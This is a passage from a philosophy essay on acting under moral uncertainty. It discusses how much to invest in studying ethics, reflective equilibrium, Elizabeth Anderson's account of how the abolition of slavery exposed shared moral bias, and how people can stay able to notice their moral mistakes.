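| 90% of the time | 8.3% | $2.3 million |
| 75% of the time | 2.9% | $300,000 |
| 70% of the time | 2.3% | Nothing |

At 70 per cent, she would buy the nets whichever option the arguments favoured. Nobody knows whether moral philosophy is 90 per cent reliable or 70, so the table is a weak basis for setting a particular budget. It does suggest that foundations are wrong to spend almost nothing on such questions, as MacAskill and colleagues say they do, while spending a lot to find the best projects within a cause they have already picked.

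Individuals could also be obliged to put a surprising amount of effort into studying ethics. In another example, a student is choosing between a career that would help her family and one that would save strangers' lives. On the figures given, she should be willing to spend a little over sixteen of her forty working years studying ethics if that would tell her for certain how to weigh the two. Real study can't guarantee certainty, and she would probably learn most of what she needs in the first few years.

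Looking into a question can also leave people less sure. New evidence can widen someone's range of probabilities, which is called *dilation*. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* points this out while arguing that knowledge is never really free. A villager who reads about duties to future people may find good arguments on both sides and be more torn than before. If her earlier confidence was unjustified, her new uncertainty is still an improvement, but it won't make voting easier.

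### Making judgements and principles fit together

The usual method for such an inquiry is *reflective equilibrium*, Rawls's term. A person starts with the moral judgements she is surest of and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever she finds less convincing, and continues until her principles and judgements are consistent.

Suppose Anna believes it is wrong to kick a dog for fun but fine to raise pigs in crowded sheds. She thinks a good explanation of the first judgement is the principle that it is wrong to cause an animal serious pain for a small benefit. But by this principle, the sheds seem wrong too. Anna is surer of the principle than of her view about pigs, so she changes her mind about pigs. Her neighbour Carl, who grew up on a pig farm, is surer that the sheds are fine than he is of the principle, so he limits the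 principle to pets. Both have followed the method correctly, and they now disagree more clearly than when they started.

Philosophers often ask people to consider rival theories and relevant facts as well, a method called *wide* reflective equilibrium. This would help if Carl's view rested on a false belief about how much pigs can suffer, but it would help less if he knew the facts and gave them little weight.

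Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013) observes that our moral views depend on our genes, culture and experiences, so we would have had different views if we had developed differently. It adds that whether we move towards other people's views because of this is up to us. Carl could therefore learn exactly why he feels as he does about pigs and decide to keep the feeling. He can't throw out every judgement that has such causes, because he would have none left to reason with, but he can be more suspicious of the ones that happen to suit him.

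### What argument missed about slavery

Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, argues that the dispute over American slavery exposes a serious weakness in methods like this. Abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule and to the equality of all people before God. Many defenders of slavery accepted both principles but disputed what followed from them. A slave owner could say that he followed the Golden Rule by being a kind master, since that was what he would want if he were a slave. Reflective equilibrium didn't clearly favour the abolitionists either, because white people on both sides shared racist and authoritarian assumptions. Anderson's explanation is that power biases people's moral beliefs, and that reasoning doesn't remove a bias shared by everyone taking part in it.

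In Britain, abolition involved much more than reasoning. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how pamphlets, poems and sermons about the slave trade spread within a few years, while local societies sent Parliament a great many petitions. A boycott of slave-grown sugar united people of different classes and religions. The movement stalled during the conservative reaction to the French Revolution, then revived because activists persisted and enslaved people in the colonies resisted. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833.

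Anderson uses Newton's story to open a lecture on this history. She argues that social movements change moral norms partly through *contention*, in which people publicly challenge a practice by acting against it, and partly by showing that another way of living is possible. Contention can expose a bias that people have failed to expose through argument. A planter could answer a sermon about equality with one about obedience, but slave rebellions made it much harder for him to keep claiming that slaves were content.

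The dispute continued after slavery ended. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson treats the new systems of paid work in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as *experiments in living*, which test moral principles by putting them into practice. She argues that such experiments are more likely to correct a bias when everyone affected helps to design them and interpret the results. If a colony produced less sugar after abolition because freed families preferred to grow their own food, a planter would call the experiment a failure even though the families might call it a success. Freed people helped to change others' understanding of freedom by contesting the terms on which they worked.

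This is a persuasive account of what philosophers tend to leave out, but it relies heavily on one long struggle. It also doesn't show that argument was useless, since people had to be persuaded before they would give up sugar. Contention by the victims clearly isn't enough. The historian Christopher Brown told the 80,000 Hours podcast that slaves in many civilisations attacked slavery from time to time, but that nobody mounted a lasting and successful moral campaign against it until the British did in the 1700s. Brown argues that if abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several independent movements. So a society can ignore its victims' protests for thousands of years, and we can't assume that somebody will correct our mistakes in time.

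### Staying able to notice mistakes

One recent proposal is to judge moral theories both by what they recommend now and by how they change in response to new cases and arguments. Nobody will finish moral inquiry in one lifetime, so it matters how well a theory helps a person keep learning.

On this view, each of the familiar theories can go wrong in a different way. A utilitarian can respond quickly to new evidence, but a small change in an estimate may reverse her decision. If she keeps her word only when she calculates that doing so is best, people will stop trusting her. Someone who follows strict rules is predictable and less likely to talk himself into something terrible, but he may be slow to see that a rule is bad. Someone who asks what a good person would do can adapt gradually, but she may adopt whatever ideals her neighbours hold. This suggests using more than one approach and reconsidering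 when they conflict. That is sensible advice for the villager, who might check whether a promise forbids the well even if she estimates that its benefits justify it.

*One counterexample is enough* (Van Hoek, 2026), which appeared during the EA Forum competition on cluelessness, makes a related argument. It challenges DiGiovanni's premise that preferring one act to another requires comparing their total consequences. Suppose someone discovers an effect that her model left out. She can add it or knowingly leave it out. If she compares these options with a model that includes the effect, she has already added it. If she uses the old model, adding it seems to make no difference. Van Hoek concludes that she should add the effect without any such comparison, because knowingly leaving it out makes the model defective.

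Whether leaving a known effect out of a model is a defect seems to depend on what the model is for. When a commenter asked, "Defective to what end?", Van Hoek answered that the model is defective as a picture of reality, whether or not leaving the effect out would have better results. But people regularly leave out effects they know about, often sensibly. Jill could ignore John's possible headaches because her figure for the partial cure already allowed for them on average.

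Van Hoek makes the more useful proposal in follow-up comments, recommending that people who can't predict the long run put some of their effort into staying able to discover that they are wrong. Van Hoek models infectious diseases at a national public health institute, and gives the example of eradicating measles. Health workers vaccinate, monitor cases, find out where their assumptions failed and change the plan. This depends on ordinary virtues as much as on data. If staff are afraid to admit mistakes, they will hide them, and the next plan will be worse.

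Experimenting can also help when people can't rank their options. *The learning trap* describes a simulation in which agents who experimented received feedback that narrowed eleven options to one, while agents who stuck with the default whenever they couldn't compare it with the alternatives learned nothing. But the real world doesn't provide such feedback about total consequences, or about whether pigs matter morally.

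### Improvement by what standard?

A slave owner could have followed much of this advice by encouraging his overseers to report problems honestly, comparing his results with those of other plantations and revising his methods every year. He would have become better at running a slave plantation. Monitoring measles corrects mistakes because everyone involved already agrees that fewer cases are better.

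The proposal about how theories change has the same gap. It compares moral theories to methods a computer can use to sort a list. Some methods are faster or more reliable than others, but anyone can check whether the finished list is in order. We have no similar way to check a moral theory's results, so we can't tell whether a theory that changes quickly is improving.

More accurate beliefs about the world would have removed some errors, such as the claim that slaves were content, but they wouldn't have persuaded an owner who knew his slaves were miserable and didn't care. The moral consensus of 1750 was even less help, because by that standard the first abolitionists were mistaken.

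In the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson describes her standard for what people owe each other as broadly contractualist, which places it in the same family as Scanlon's theory. Such a view can explain why the slaves' complaints counted for more than the planters'. Both groups had a stake in the outcome, so self-interest can't be the reason to discount only the planters' complaints. Their complaints counted for less because they had no right to the labour they stood to lose. That seems clearly correct, but it is a moral judgement, and we needed it to recognise abolition as a correction.

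Moral correction is still possible. We can be sure that ending slavery was an improvement without knowing what a perfect society would be like, just as Toulmin's commissioners were surer of their verdicts than of their principles. We can also revise our standard bit by bit. Someone who begins by caring only about her own village's suffering may come to see that she has no good reason to stop there. But she relies on other judgements to reach that conclusion, and all of them could pass every test she knows and still be mistaken. If she admits that Carl could be wrong in this way, she should admit that she could be too.

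The villages could start with a small trial well, measure the water level every year and agree to stop if it falls too fast. Everyone old enough to vote might accept a rate that would leave the ground dry in thirty years. Whether that rate is too fast depends on what the villagers owe to the people who will live there afterwards, and they would have to decide that before they could use the measurements to tell when to stop.
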